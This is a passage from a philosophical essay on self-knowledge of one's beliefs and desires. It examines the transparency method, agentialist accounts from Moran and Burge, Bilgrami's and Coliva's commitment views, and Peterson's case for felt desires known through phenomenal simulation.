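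But even if Gendler is right and Nick only has an alief, his answer to his friend is a bad guide to what he will do at dinner. If the question is whether the transparency method can reveal a disposition, an undetected alief is as much a problem as an undetected belief. Gendler's proposal saves the method as a way of finding out what one believes by excluding many of Nick's dispositions from what he believes.

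Gertler also considers an objection based on a puzzle from G. E. Moore. If Nick discovers his superstition, he can truly say, "Spilling salt does not bring bad luck, but I believe that it does." Sentences of this form sound absurd, although both halves may be true. Gertler thinks the absurdity disappears once we distinguish a judgment from a dispositional belief. Nick now judges that spilling salt is harmless, but he still has the dispositional belief that it brings bad luck. She observes that people say such things quite often in therapy, for instance when they realise they still believe someone wronged them although they can see that he didn't.

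Nishi Shah and J. David Velleman hold that a train of thought like Nick's is irrational. Gertler grants that an ideally rational person would never need it. But Nick deserves some credit for admitting a belief he finds embarrassing, and he probably has to admit it before he can get rid of it.

Byrne suggested a different reply, that Nick does believe that spilling salt is harmless, since he says so, remembers why, and argues with his relatives about it. Gertler accepts this, but thinks Nick may have two contradictory beliefs, one because of what he has endorsed and can recall, and the other because of how he acts and feels. Using the transparency method, Nick will find the first and miss the second, which is enough for her argument. Anyone who denies that a person can hold contradictory beliefs would have to decide which of Nick's dispositions matter more, and Gertler sees no reason to favour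 the ones that show up in what he says.

### Lucy's reasons

Nick keeps his belief although his evidence is against it. Lucy, Gertler's other example, has good evidence for her belief but fails to think of it. She has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. When someone asks her about their future, she considers whether he would make a good husband. She happens to be worried about money, and it occurs to her that he has poor prospects because he is obsessed with playing the piano. She answers that she doubts they will ever marry. If she had weighed everything she knows about him, his income would have mattered very little.

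Gertler based this case loosely on a study by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, *Why do I love thee?* (1993), which examined how repeated introspection affects people's attitudes towards their relationships. Wilson and Kraft found that people who were asked why they felt as they did about a partner tended to give reasons that were plausible and easy to think of and put into words. Such reasons may not be typical of what causes the feelings, so they may suggest a different attitude from the one the person had before. They also noted that people often changed their attitudes to fit the reasons they had given.

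If Lucy is like this, her answer may go wrong in two ways. She may report a doubt that doesn't match her standing belief, or the question may change the belief itself, so that her answer becomes true only because she gave it. In the second case, her later behaviour would match her answer, and an observer might take this as proof that she had known what she believed before she was asked.

The research supports Gertler less directly than this suggests. Wilson and Kraft studied feelings, and Gertler thinks their results extend easily to beliefs because feelings about a partner and beliefs about the relationship are so closely connected. But a woman can feel cooler towards a man after listing his faults and still fully expect to marry him. The effect also concerns people who look for reasons. Someone using BEL has to consider whether she and her partner will marry, which does not always require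 asking why. If Lucy settled the question years ago, the answer may come to mind before she has thought about pianos or money. The findings are therefore most worrying for someone who works out her answer afresh, as people tend to do when a question is important or somebody presses them.

Another version of the transparency method has the same weakness. Jordi Fernández argued that the same apparent evidence can support both a belief and the belief that one has it. If a man seems to see rain, he is entitled to believe that it is raining and to believe that he believes it, because people generally believe what they seem to see. Gertler answers that people generally *judge* in line with the evidence in front of them, but that their standing beliefs may not match it. Lucy, for example, has evidence that she will not marry Schroeder, but she dispositionally believes that she will.

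### From the desirable to the desired

Some philosophers who find the method attractive for belief think it obviously fails for desire. A person can ask whether it is raining instead of asking whether she believes it is, but David Finkelstein could find no question about the world to replace "Do I want this?" Byrne thinks there is one. When a companion asks him whether he wants to go to the sushi bar across town or the Indian restaurant across the street, he thinks about the food, the décor and how hard it is to get there. If the Indian restaurant seems better overall, he says he wants to go there.

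He first considers the rule that if doing something is the best option, one should believe that one wants to do it. This is too narrow, because he may also want to go to the sushi bar although it comes second. It is also too broad. He imagines disliking both cuisines and his companion too, who would take offence if he cancelled and would then refuse to publish his poetry. Dinner at the Indian restaurant is his best option, but he doesn't want to go. So he replaces "best" with "desirable" and arrives at the rule he calls DES:

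*If doing A is a desirable option, believe that you want to do A.*

Byrne uses "desirable" to mean having qualities that make people want a thing, such as being pleasant or excellent. The rule would be circular if "desirable" meant that the person already wants the thing. For example, when Byrne wonders whether to join a discussion in his department's lounge, he considers whether the others will applaud him or he will make an embarrassing mistake. He doesn't count his wanting to join as a further reason to join.

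The case of the reluctant dinner guest makes it hard to combine DES with the action account of desire. On that account, if he is disposed to do what will get him to the restaurant, he wants to go, just as Peterson says that Schueler wants to attend the parents' meeting. But under Byrne's companion rule, one should believe that one does not want an undesirable option, so the guest will say that he doesn't want to go. Byrne replies that he is trying to explain what an ordinary person knows about his wants, not what a philosopher with a theory would say about them. This is a reasonable aim, but it means that the method gives access to desires as people ordinarily speak of them, and may not give access to dispositions to act.

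### The bicycle ride

DES does not guarantee a true conclusion, although BEL is supposed to. Byrne himself gives the example of a man lying miserable on the sofa. The man knows that a bicycle ride by the river would be desirable, since the sun is out, the birds are singing, and the exercise would cheer him up, but he does not want to go. He has no stronger desire to stay where he is, because he does not care either way.

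Byrne does not think this is fatal. People mostly want what they think desirable, so following the rule will usually lead them to the right answer, even when they are wrong about what is desirable. And the man on the sofa can tell that he doesn't want to go cycling. To explain how, Byrne proposes an exception. A person will not conclude from DES that she wants to do something if she believes that she intends to do something else, that she can't do both, and that the other thing is neither desirable nor better overall. The man intends to stay on the sofa and sees nothing good about it. Byrne suggests that if he really wanted to go cycling, nothing would be stopping him, since the bicycle is right there.

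The man's reasoning is sensible, but he is no longer learning about his desire by thinking about cycling. He relies on what someone who wanted to cycle would do in his position, and Gertler doubts that people can know this kind of counterfactual by a first-personal method. His sister could draw the same conclusion if she knew that he intended to stay on the sofa and that he thought it pointless. Byrne can answer that the man has his own way of knowing what he intends, and Byrne has argued elsewhere that this too works by thinking about the world. In that case, only the first stage of the man's method is exclusive to him, as was true of Katherine's.

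A strict dispositionalist might deny that the rule fails here, because the man may still want to go cycling while his misery masks the desire. But the misery may instead have removed the desire. He will find the ride equally desirable either way, so he can't tell which has happened by thinking about the river and the sunshine.

In 2013, Lauren Ashwell changed the example so that Byrne's exception no longer applies. Suppose the man also thinks staying on the sofa is desirable, since it is comfortable and takes less effort than getting up. He might still know that he doesn't want to go cycling. But because he now sees something desirable in what he intends to do, the exception gives him no reason to resist concluding that he wants to cycle. Ashwell suggests that he knows he doesn't want to go because cycling *appears* undesirable to him, whatever he judges about it.

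In a 2018 book, Byrne answered that a bad feature of cycling, such as being tiring, can outweigh all the good ones. Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, points out that this does not cover a man who takes the effort into account and still judges cycling desirable. Roche holds that people should base the method on what they find desirable all things considered. Ashwell's man may think only that cycling is desirable in some respects, and his apathy may lead him to judge it undesirable on the whole. The method would then give him the right answer. If he does judge it desirable on the whole, Roche says, he may know by inference from his behaviour, circumstances or feelings that he does not want to go.

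The first reply changes the example. Most people who have been depressed will recognise the state of seeing that something would be worth doing, all things considered, and not wanting to do it. The second reply is more plausible, but it implies that the man learns what he wants in another way. Roche accepts this, because he claims only that the transparency method is one of several people use, and that it is highly reliable on the whole.

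### How often judgment and desire agree

Roche thinks that cases like the man on the sofa attract attention because they are unusual, while ordinary cases, in which desire and judgment agree, are too dull to discuss. A father wants his children to be healthy and judges that this would be desirable. A woman doesn't want mayonnaise on her sandwich and doesn't think it would make the sandwich better. Desires and judgments agree in such cases because they often have the same causes. For example, Roche wants to watch the television series *Severance* tonight partly because he is interested in personal identity, and the same interest leads him to judge that watching it would be desirable.

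The common cause is a good reason to expect the desire and the judgment to agree, but it also shows where they won't. Low spirits can remove a desire, and a craving can add one, while the judgment stays the same. We can't tell from Roche's dull examples how often this happens. Some of them also give little support to a uniquely first-personal method, because any stranger would guess that a father wants his children to be healthy.

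Cravings are a particular difficulty for the transparency method. Roche describes Sinclair, who has decided he urgently needs to stop smoking. As his break approaches, he keeps checking his watch, glances at the bag where a colleague keeps her cigarettes, and says he would love a cigarette when he means to say coffee. But he judges that smoking one would be undesirable, all things considered, so by the method he would conclude that he doesn't want one.

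Roche suggests that this may be correct, because Sinclair may have an urge for nicotine rather than a desire. He argues that urges are always conscious and happening now, whereas desires respond at least somewhat to reasons. Gary Watson's example of a mother who momentarily wants to drown her screaming baby may also involve an urge. Someone who holds the action account cannot easily accept that Sinclair has only an urge. If he would take a cigarette as soon as his colleague offered one, he is disposed to act in a way that gets him a cigarette, so on that account he wants it.

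If the distinction fails, Roche allows that Sinclair wants a cigarette and knows it. Sinclair may never use the transparency method, because the evidence of his wandering eyes and the pictures in his head is overwhelming. Or he may use it, conclude that he doesn't want to smoke, then abandon that conclusion because he trusts the evidence more. In Roche's view, nobody is aware of using the method, so Sinclair can't tell by introspection which of his conclusions came from it. But if he is right to trust the evidence, it was a better guide to what he would do on his break than his judgment about whether smoking is desirable.

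Carson's thirst looks like an easy case by comparison, since he both wants water and judges that a drink would be desirable. But suppose he has a companion in the desert who is strong enough to drink but so listless from the heat that she would leave a bottle beside her untouched. Like him, she knows that water would be pleasant and do her good. If each of them thinks only about the water, both will conclude that they want some.

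## Whether rational agency gives access to one's attitudes

Carson cannot decide whether to be thirsty, but he does have to decide whether to stay on the road or cut across the desert. Once he has decided to stay on the road, he hardly needs to examine his mind to find out what he intends, because he has just made the decision himself.

Some philosophers think that people know many of their beliefs and intentions through rational agency. Gertler (2018), in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, calls this view agentialism and counts Richard Moran, Tyler Burge and Akeel Bilgrami among its defenders. Agentialists accept that people know their pains by noticing them. But people hold beliefs for reasons and are responsible for them, and agentialists think that someone who merely noticed a belief in herself, as she might notice an ache, would not be treating it as her own. If they are right, a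 person might know some of her dispositions because she is responsible for having them, without detecting them.

One difficulty is that shaping something and knowing it seem to involve influence in opposite directions. Gertler illustrates this in a 2022 handbook chapter, *Agency and self-knowledge*, with the example of kicking a can. When she kicks the can, she affects it, but when she sees it bounce down the road, it affects her. An account of how people shape their attitudes may therefore explain nothing about how they know them.

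Gertler's example of Nigella and Nigel shows how someone can know of an intention without being answerable for it. Nigella wants to make aubergine parmigiana but hates shopping, so she persuades her brother Nigel to plan to cook it, knowing that he will then buy the ingredients. She means to cook it herself, because he cooks badly. Nigella may know what Nigel intends, since she brought it about, but only he has to justify the intention by giving reasons for him to cook. Gertler calls this answerability agential authority. It is all or nothing, whereas one person can be somewhat better placed than another to know what somebody intends. Agentialists have to explain how being answerable for an attitude helps a person to know that she has it.

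### Moran's right to assume

Moran, like Byrne, endorses the transparency method. Byrne defends it as reliable, while Moran holds that considering the reasons for a belief can settle what one believes. Lucy O'Brien and Sydney Shoemaker asked him how settling a belief this way could give anyone knowledge of it. Peterson, following Gertler's 2011 book, reconstructs Moran's answer roughly as follows.

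1. People reason critically about what to believe and do.
2. To do so, they must think of themselves as agents whose reasons determine their attitudes.
3. They cannot verify that their reasons do this, because they would have to consider their attitudes in isolation from their reasons.
4. They therefore have a right to assume it.
5. If they have that right, they may also assume that they learn what their attitudes are by considering their reasons.

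Moran supports the second step with Sartre's example of a gambler who has concluded that he should quit and then studies himself to predict whether he will. In Moran's view, the gambler cannot keep doing this and still think of himself as deliberating, because he is treating it as an open question whether his conclusion will have any effect.

This is a good description of what deciding is like. But a man who has already quit gambling four times has excellent reason to look at his record, and his wife, who is not the one deciding, may reasonably expect him to be gambling again within days. Even if he can't make a decision without assuming that it will stick, that assumption may be false.

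Christopher Peacocke described an example of reasoning that seems to need no such assumption. A woman comes home, sees no car in the driveway and infers that her husband is still out. Then she remembers him saying that the brakes were faulty. He may have taken the car to be repaired and come back by public transport, so she suspends her belief. Finally she reflects that he would never have risked driving with bad brakes, and concludes that he is at home. She has assessed her evidence, given up a belief and formed a new one by thinking only about the car and her husband. Peterson concludes that people can reason critically without thinking of themselves as agents whose reasons determine their attitudes.

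Moran could answer that she is not reasoning critically in his sense, because she never steps back to ask whether she ought to believe what she does. Peterson replies that the more Moran requires of critical reasoning, the less obvious it is that people engage in it. People do sometimes engage in it, however. For example, a juror whom the judge has told to disregard a newspaper story has to ask which of her beliefs came from it. Moran's argument may hold for cases like the juror's, but then it does not explain how people know their beliefs the rest of the time.

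### Burge's juror

Burge's 1996 argument begins with this more reflective kind of reasoning. Rational agents are obliged to satisfy certain norms, such as the norm that their beliefs should fit their evidence. To satisfy some of these norms, they must examine their beliefs critically, and they can't do that without knowing what they believe. Since nobody is obliged to do the impossible, rational agents must be capable of such knowledge.

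Empiricists, who think that self-knowledge, like other knowledge, rests on evidence or reliability, can accept all of this. David Armstrong, who believed in an inner scanner, also thought that purposeful thinking requires some way of keeping track of one's mental states. Burge therefore needs the stronger premise that critical reasoning requires *non-empirical* knowledge of one's attitudes.

Burge defends this premise with the example of a juror who knows that he believes the defendant is guilty. The juror realises that his evidence is very weak, but the belief persists, so he has to find a way to get rid of it. Burge denies that this is critical reasoning, because in critical reasoning, recognising that a belief is unjustified removes it immediately. He thinks people who knew their beliefs only by observation would always lack this immediate connection. On his account, people are entitled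 to their judgments about their own attitudes partly because these judgments are reliable in normal circumstances, and partly because people could not meet their rational obligations without them.

Gertler answers with an example of two jurors. Both find out what they believe by picturing the defendant, noticing that he looks guilty in the image, and inferring that they believe he is guilty. Both then review the prosecution's case and see how weak it is. The first juror stops believing that the defendant is guilty. The second is still inclined to believe it, and has to keep imagining the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime, as he claimed to be, until the belief fades. Only the first reasons critically in Burge's sense. Yet both learned of their beliefs in the same way, and they differ only later, in how their reasons affect those beliefs.

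Gertler compares the second juror to Sebastian Gallegos, a Marine corporal who lost an arm in Afghanistan. Before his injury, Gallegos could salute an officer without thinking about how to raise his arm. While learning to use a prosthetic arm, he has to think about flexing a biceps he no longer has. Gertler says that a person occupies the "agential position" on doing something when she can do it directly on the basis of her reasons. Gallegos loses this position on saluting and may regain it with practice. Critical reasoning also requires the right sort of reasons, since someone might train herself to drop thoughts just as directly because they are upsetting.

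Gertler does not claim to have refuted agentialism, but her example shows that a person can learn of a belief by inference and still revise it directly, which Burge's premise denies. The paper *More than Just a Passing Cognitive Show* objects that if people could know their attitudes only in the empiricist's way, they would be estranged from them, as if they were watching films of their inner lives. The comparison seems apt for the second juror. It fits the first much less well, because that juror can revise a belief after finding fault with it, while someone watching a film cannot change the plot.

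The example also shows when the transparency method can be trusted. The first juror can safely infer from the weakness of the evidence that she does not believe the defendant is guilty, because she drops beliefs she finds unsupported. If the second juror made the same inference, he would be wrong. Neither can learn which kind of juror they are by thinking about the evidence. Gertler suggests that the first may have evidence that her beliefs tend to follow her reasons when she has little emotional stake in the matter. But this evidence is about her past, and a friend who has argued with her for years may have more of it.

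### Roy's restaurant

A person's beliefs may also match his reasons because the beliefs have shaped the reasons. In Gertler's example, Roy's daughter asks him for a loan to open a restaurant. Roy knows that most restaurants close within a year, but he loves his daughter and hopes she will succeed, so he takes this fact less seriously than he would if a stranger had asked. He overlooks her lack of business experience, gives too much weight to her cooking, and concludes that the restaurant will probably do well.

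Roy can report this belief correctly by considering what he takes to be the evidence. The transparency method works for him, but not for the reason Moran gives, because Roy was optimistic before he deliberated and his optimism determined what he counted as a good reason. Roy's case supports an empiricist defence of the method, which requires only that belief reliably match apparent evidence. It also makes it harder to see how people's rationality could entitle them to assume this match.

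Victoria McGeer argues that people with ordinary biases sometimes have to look at themselves from the outside to take responsibility for their attitudes. Moran considers such detachment a kind of alienation, but Roy may need it before he writes the cheque.

### How much knowledge critical reasoning requires

Peterson makes the same two objections to Moran and Burge. First, their arguments show at most that people know their attitudes, or may assume that they do. The arguments do not show that this knowledge is close to certain, because someone can examine and revise her beliefs without being nearly infallible about what they are.

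One reply is that a critical reasoner has to keep track of many beliefs at once. Suppose she checks ten of them for consistency, and each of her judgments about what she believes has a 0.95 probability of being correct, independently of the others. The probability that all ten are correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. To raise that to 0.99, each judgment would need a probability of about 0.999. Reasoning about groups of beliefs might therefore require something close to the security Peterson asks for.

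But people seldom have to get ten such judgments right all at once. They usually consider a few beliefs at a time and can go back if something seems wrong. Gertler observes that rational obligations presumably do not require anyone to be an ideal reasoner. The calculation shows why very secure self-knowledge would be useful, but Burge's argument works only if people couldn't meet their obligations without it. Peterson's first objection therefore succeeds against both arguments as they stand.

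His second objection is that the arguments may cover only attitudes that a person forms or avows now. Avowing a belief, in Moran's sense, is a mental act of committing oneself to it in the light of one's reasons. Even if a person thereby knows what she judges, she still has to infer that she has a matching standing belief. Moran says that he wants to explain knowledge of standing attitudes, but if this objection is right, his method does not explain it. Peterson argues against Burge that knowing one's occurrent attitudes might be enough for critical reasoning.

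Critical reasoning has to cover standing beliefs as well as passing thoughts. After two weeks of evidence, a juror has a standing belief about the defendant that will affect her vote whether or not she is thinking about it. If she could examine only her passing thoughts, she would leave almost everything she believes unexamined, so Burge can reasonably insist that rational norms apply to her standing beliefs too. But she may examine these by calling them to mind one at a time, much as Otto, in Gertler's version of his story, retrieves an address from the computer linked to his brain. Correcting a judgment may also leave the standing belief in place, as it does for the juror who cannot shake off his belief. Burge's argument gives us a reason to want access to standing beliefs, but it doesn't show that people have a first-personal method for getting it.

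Intentions are a better case for Moran's view. Someone who decides to cook risotto tonight forms an intention that lasts until dinner, and she seems to know of it by deciding. How much this tells her about what she would do is a separate question.

Desires are a worse problem for the rational agency view. Moran suggests that a person can find out whether he wants a career in medicine by considering whether it is worth wanting. Peterson imagines Sandy, who judges that it is, but only because other people have influenced him. Sandy keeps putting off his pre-medical courses, and any mention of his future career puts him in a bad mood. On the action account, he does not want to be a doctor, but Moran's method would lead him to say that he does.

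The theory may not cover Carson's desire for water. Gertler says agentialists treat flavour preferences as passive states, like pains, because nobody can argue a person out of preferring pistachio ice cream to vanilla. Arguing Carson out of wanting water would be equally hard.

### Shoemaker's two causal roles

Sydney Shoemaker, who is not an agentialist, connects self-knowledge with rationality in another way. He is a functionalist, so he defines pain by its causal role. Tissue damage causes pain, and pain causes wincing and a desire for it to stop. Shoemaker calls whatever plays this role in a given kind of creature the "core realization" of pain. In humans, it might be the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre.

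In a rational person who has the concept of pain, the *belief* that she is in pain also typically causes a desire for the pain to stop. Shoemaker proposes that a single brain event realises both the pain and the belief, so the pain does not cause the belief, whereas on the inner sense theory it does. If a creature that feels pain becomes intelligent enough to have beliefs about its pain, it need not acquire a separate state, because the state it already has can also play the role of the belief. It follows that a rational person cannot be in pain without believing truly that she is.

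A strict dispositionalist would like the same to be true of desire. If the state that disposes Carson to drink is also his belief that he wants to, he needs no scanner to detect his disposition. But Shoemaker's proposal guarantees only that someone who has the state will believe that she has it, not yet that everyone with the belief has the state, since something else might play the belief's role when the state is absent. Peterson suggests also requiring that the person would not hold the belief unless it were true. This would help with security, but the theory still needs an explanation of why actual people meet the requirement.

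Shoemaker implies that his account extends to desire but does not work out how. Peterson tries to extend it and finds that the role of a desire does not match well with the role of a belief that one has it. Desires typically lead to action, and people often act on desires they don't know they have. He describes a man who realises that he wants to be with someone only by noticing that he keeps blushing. A graduate student may sincerely believe that she does not want a job at a research university while worrying about whether UCLA has received her application. If her desire were also a belief that she has it, she would believe both that she wants the job and that she does not.

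A defender can say that such people are not fully rational, and that the theory is about rational agents. Peterson objects that these cases are common, that many of the people in them have done nothing obviously irrational, and that, on this view, most of us would be irrational about our desires. The defender might accept this and treat rationality as an ideal that people approach to different degrees. Carson probably comes close to this ideal where water is concerned. But the student does not notice that she falls short of it, because nothing seems to be missing when she considers her ambitions.

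Declan Smithies makes an even stronger claim, that rational thinkers know all their beliefs. He argues that this best explains why it is always irrational to believe something like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Gertler (2021), in *Self-Knowledge and Ideal Rationality*, questions this inference because a thinker could avoid that belief by never denying that she believes it is raining, without having any opinion about her own mind. Parrott (2017), in *Self blindness and self knowledge*, also bases first-person access on rational thought, but argues that his account explains people's mistakes and ignorance better than theories like Shoemaker's.

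Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, defends a constitutive theory for agents who meet certain background conditions. For these agents, he holds, secure and exclusive self-knowledge is part of the attitude itself. If he is right, they have more than the ordinary knowledge that Peterson finds in Moran and Burge. An externalist could be satisfied as long as the conditions hold, but an internalist would still ask what reason the graduate student has to think she meets them.

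### Commitments

Bilgrami thinks much of the trouble comes from an ambiguity in the words "belief" and "desire". A man's desire to smoke may be an urge, which is a disposition, or a commitment, which is his view that he ought to smoke. If he never acted on the supposed urge, even in suitable conditions, we would doubt that he had it. But people often fail to live up to their commitments and still have them, provided they are prepared to accept criticism and try to do better.

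Bilgrami argues that people can't be wrong when they believe that they have a commitment. He considers a woman who sincerely says she believes that her health is fine, although her friends can see that she is anxious about it. He holds that she does believe she is healthy, as a commitment, and that she also has a second belief, of which she is unaware, that she is or might be ill. The simplest diagnosis would be that she is mistaken about what she believes. But to establish that she was sincere, we would have to show that she would accept criticism for not living up to what she said and would try to do better. Those are also the conditions for having the commitment, so she can't sincerely avow it without having it.

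Annalisa Coliva explains access to one's own attitudes by arguing that avowing an attitude can create it. As Gertler describes her view, a rational person who has the relevant concepts takes on a commitment by judging "I intend to cook dinner", just as they would by saying "I promise to buy you an ice cream". Coliva also applies this to desires that people hold rationally.

Both philosophers agree with much of what Gertler says about dispositions. In *Self-Knowing Interpreters*, Coliva draws on Gertler's discussion of people who expect winning the lottery to make them permanently happier, although winners soon return to their usual level of happiness. Coliva concludes that people know such dispositions, if at all, in a third-personal way. Imagining how one would react to winning is much like imagining how a friend would.

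Bilgrami and Coliva disagree with Gertler about what a belief is. She thinks Nick's dread and his habit of throwing salt are enough for him to believe that spilt salt brings bad luck. They can say that he believes this only as a disposition, and that as a commitment he believes spilt salt is harmless. They can therefore accept that people lack first-personal authority over their dispositions and still hold that people have it over their beliefs, in the sense that matters for responsibility.

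Bilgrami also argues that beliefs in this sense can't be ordinary dispositions. He adapts G. E. Moore's argument about goodness, pointing out that someone can always sensibly ask, "I am disposed to do this, but ought I to?" If having the commitment just meant having the disposition, the question would be as empty as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. A dispositionalist might say that the commitment and the disposition are the same thing even though the words differ in meaning, as with water and H₂O. Bilgrami replies that we must then say what the word for the commitment means, and that if we explain it only in terms of dispositions, Moore's question arises again.

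Even if this argument works, whether someone has a commitment still depends on counterfactuals. The woman has one only if she would accept criticism on becoming aware of her anxious behaviour, and Bilgrami allows that this may involve a second-order disposition. If she would instead lose her temper and defend herself, he would have to say that she had not been sincere and had never really believed that she had the commitment. This preserves the guarantee, but if sincerity depends on how she would take criticism, she cannot be more certain that she is sincere than that she would accept criticism.

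Coliva's account seems less vulnerable, because the judgment itself creates the commitment. Gertler grants that people know the commitments they create this way, but observes that this does not explain how they know attitudes they formed in other ways. Coliva does not claim that it does, so Peterson's second objection applies to her view only if we ask it to explain all self-knowledge of attitudes.

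The distinction also changes what someone learns when she learns what she wants. Carson's listless companion may sincerely judge that she ought to drink and reproach herself for not picking up the bottle. If wanting water is a commitment, she may want it as much as Carson does and know this equally well, but neither of them can tell from this knowledge who will reach for the bottle.

Bilgrami makes one claim that extends to dispositions. P. F. Strawson argued that when we resent what someone has done, we presuppose that she acted freely. Bilgrami adds that our resentment is justified only if she also knew the attitudes she acted on. He concludes that people know the dispositions that are tied to actions others could justifiably hold them to account for. If this were a form of privileged access, Gertler's conclusion would be false for a large class of dispositions.

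Krista Lawlor objects that when a self-deceived person hurts someone out of spite, we blame her for the spite as well as for her ignorance. Bilgrami agrees that we do, but thinks we are not justified. Gertler replies that people often don't know what motivates them, so Bilgrami's view may imply that they are responsible for far fewer actions than we ordinarily suppose. His view also doesn't give people a way to find out about their own dispositions. His principle implies that others should not resent the self-deceived person for spite she is unaware of, and it could be true even if people knew very few of their dispositions.

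## Whether some desires are felt states

Carson and his listless companion both judge that a drink would be desirable, but only Carson feels drawn to the thought of water. Peterson thinks this felt attraction is itself a desire. If he is right, strict dispositionalism is false, and Carson may be able to learn what he wants by attending to a present experience.

### The argument for felt desires

The first three steps of the argument in chapter 4 of the dissertation establish that some desires are felt, and the last two use this as a premise against strict dispositionalism.

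1. A desire is whatever state plays the causal role of desire.
2. Some states that play this role have the felt quality of attraction.
3. So some desires are felt.
4. No dispositional state is felt.
5. So not all desires are dispositional states.

Peterson takes the term "attraction" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Attraction can fill a person's mind when she longs to see someone she loves, or be so faint that she doesn't notice it. It may begin when she sees something good in a prospect, or a bodily sensation such as thirst may cause it.

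His view of the causal role is close to the action account, but he adds that perceptions, beliefs and other desires typically cause a desire. He therefore largely agrees with strict dispositionalists about what desires do, but disagrees about which state should be called a desire.

The first premise requires realizer functionalism. Realizer functionalists, such as David Armstrong and David Lewis, identify Carson's desire with the state that moves him to act. Role functionalists identify it with the state of having some further state that moves him to act, so on their view an attraction could move him towards a tap without being his desire. Similarly, if a sleeping pill works because it contains a certain chemical, we might call the chemical itself the sedative, or we might say that being a sedative is the property of containing something that causes sleep. Role functionalists treat desire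 in the second way.

Peterson thinks other defenders of felt attitudes have overlooked this. Galen Strawson, for example, compared two people who hear the same words when only one understands the language. Their experiences seem to differ. But a role functionalist can accept that they differ and say that the feeling belongs to whatever state realises the understanding, not to the understanding itself.

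The main reason to prefer role functionalism is that very different animals seem to share mental states. An octopus can presumably be in pain, although its nervous system is unlike ours. If pain is the state that plays the pain role, as realizer functionalism holds, then human pain and octopus pain are probably different states. Peterson accepts the parallel conclusion for desire, and adds that realizer functionalism makes it easier to see how mental states cause anything. When someone stubs her toe, the state that plays the pain role already explains why she grimaces. The fact that she has some state playing that role does not seem to add to the explanation.

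Realizer functionalism leaves open which state plays the role of desire. To identify it, Peterson uses a scene from Theodore Dreiser's novel *Sister Carrie*, in which Carrie walks through a Chicago department store for the first time and feels "the drag of desire" from the slippers, ribbons and purses. He asks us to suppose that she has enough money and buys them. He thinks the best explanation is that this felt drag, together with her beliefs, moved her to do so. He cannot see what else could make an occurrent desire produce action, and concludes that all occurrent desires involve attraction.

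This describes Carrie well, but it doesn't obviously describe someone who gets up to close a window. Peterson can say that the attraction is too faint to notice, but then the person's experience gives no evidence that it is there. And even in Carrie's case, a single standing state might cause both the feeling and the purchase.

### A manifestation or the desire itself

A strict dispositionalist can therefore accept that Carson feels drawn to water but deny that this feeling is his desire. On her view, the feeling is one manifestation of his desire, which is a standing state that disposes him to feel drawn to water and to drink it.

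Peterson replies that attraction is what moves people to act, and that he does not know how a standing state without any feel could do so. This is not a strong objection, because Carson's belief that the tap is behind the petrol station can guide him round the building without his feeling anything distinctive about the tap's location. A brain state that never becomes conscious might also move his legs.

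Peterson still counts standing states as desires, because their essential manifestations are occurrent desires, which can lead a person to act. Both sides can therefore agree that a standing state exists and gives rise to feelings of attraction. They disagree partly about which of the two is a desire in the primary sense.

The fourth premise is less controversial. Peterson follows Tim Crane in holding that occurrent states are events that one can time, more or less precisely. An ache or a craving may last ten minutes. A disposition has no feel of its own, even if its manifestations do. An experience can dispose someone to act, as pain disposes people to pull away, but that doesn't make the experience a dispositional state in the sense relevant to the argument.

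Realizer functionalism also changes what Carson has to know. Suppose again that he reaches the petrol station and inexplicably leaves a safe bottle of water unopened. On the action account, he did not want water. On a view like Lewis's, which assigns mental states to kinds of creature, he may still have wanted it, because he was in the state that generally moves human beings to get water. So he can be right about his desire even if he is wrong about what he would do.

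This reply depends on the size of the group. Peterson allows that different brain states might play the same role even within one species, in which case philosophers would have to define desire for narrower groups of organisms. If the group were Carson alone, whether he had a desire would once more depend on what the state tended to do in him, and Gertler's question about his counterfactuals would apply again.

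### Whether attraction is a sensation

The philosopher Jesse Prinz denies that desire has a single feel. If he wants his candidate to win an election, he may feel nervous anticipation, delight at the thought of victory and despair at the thought of defeat. Peterson answers that feeling drawn to something is neither anticipation nor delight. People can feel drawn to something they don't expect to get, and an alcoholic can feel drawn to a drink without anything like delight.

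Strict dispositionalism is false if any desire is felt, whether or not the feeling is a sensation. But a person who identifies her desires by how they feel needs a feeling that reliably distinguishes them from other states. Nervousness would be a poor guide, because it accompanies fear as well as hope. *Emotional Phenomenology* (2015), a post on the Brains blog, gives some independent support for such a feeling. It proposes that conscious belief and conscious desire each have a subtle felt property that the other lacks. For belief, the property is presenting something as true. The post acknowledges that it is tricky to say exactly how the two experiences differ.

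The man who wants to shovel his driveway to keep a promise is a harder case. He may feel drawn to keeping the promise even if he takes no pleasure in the thought, since attraction need not be pleasant. But he might also go out to shovel after noticing only the thought "I said I would", and no feeling of attraction.

Peterson has no easy way to describe this man. He doubts that standing desires produce action by themselves, and he rejects Schueler's claim that a sense of duty can move someone who has no desire to act. He therefore has to say that the man feels an attraction he hasn't noticed, and the main reason for saying so is the theory that every occurrent desire involves a felt attraction.

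### Phenomenal simulation

Peterson proposes that people know their felt desires through what he calls phenomenal simulation, in which they consider a possibility and notice whether they feel attracted to it. In his example, a diner wonders whether she wants an eggplant soufflé, thinks of ordering one, and finds that the idea attracts her. In doing so, she forms an occurrent desire for the soufflé.

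Applied to Carson, the full method has five steps.

1. He thinks of drinking water and notices that he feels drawn to it.
2. He adopts what Gertler calls an attitude of "scrupulous caution", setting aside any assumptions about what caused the feeling or how other people would classify it.
3. He judges, "I am experiencing *this* towards drinking water", where "this" picks out the feeling itself.
4. He notices that his judgment matches the feeling.
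5. He recognises the feeling as wanting, and judges that he wants water.

The second step is meant to stop him from reading too much into his experience. Someone who looks at a Dalmatian may think she is having an experience of 101 spots when the experience contains 105. If she is careful, she will judge only that she is having an experience of many spots.

The third step relies on the acquaintance theorists' idea that a feeling can be part of the judgment about it, so "this" cannot refer to a feeling that Carson isn't having. Peterson, an internalist, does not think this guarantee alone gives Carson privileged access. Carson must also be aware of the feeling, of his judgment, and of the fit between them. He then has in mind everything that makes the judgment true, and nobody else can attend to his feeling or compare it with his judgment in this way.

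Peterson wants the person using the method to notice an attraction she feels now, and he treats this attraction as the desire she is trying to know about. The method therefore does not require Carson to predict anything. Psychologists have studied a similar exercise in which people imagine a future situation and notice how it would make them feel, to discover an unconscious motive or a standing attitude.

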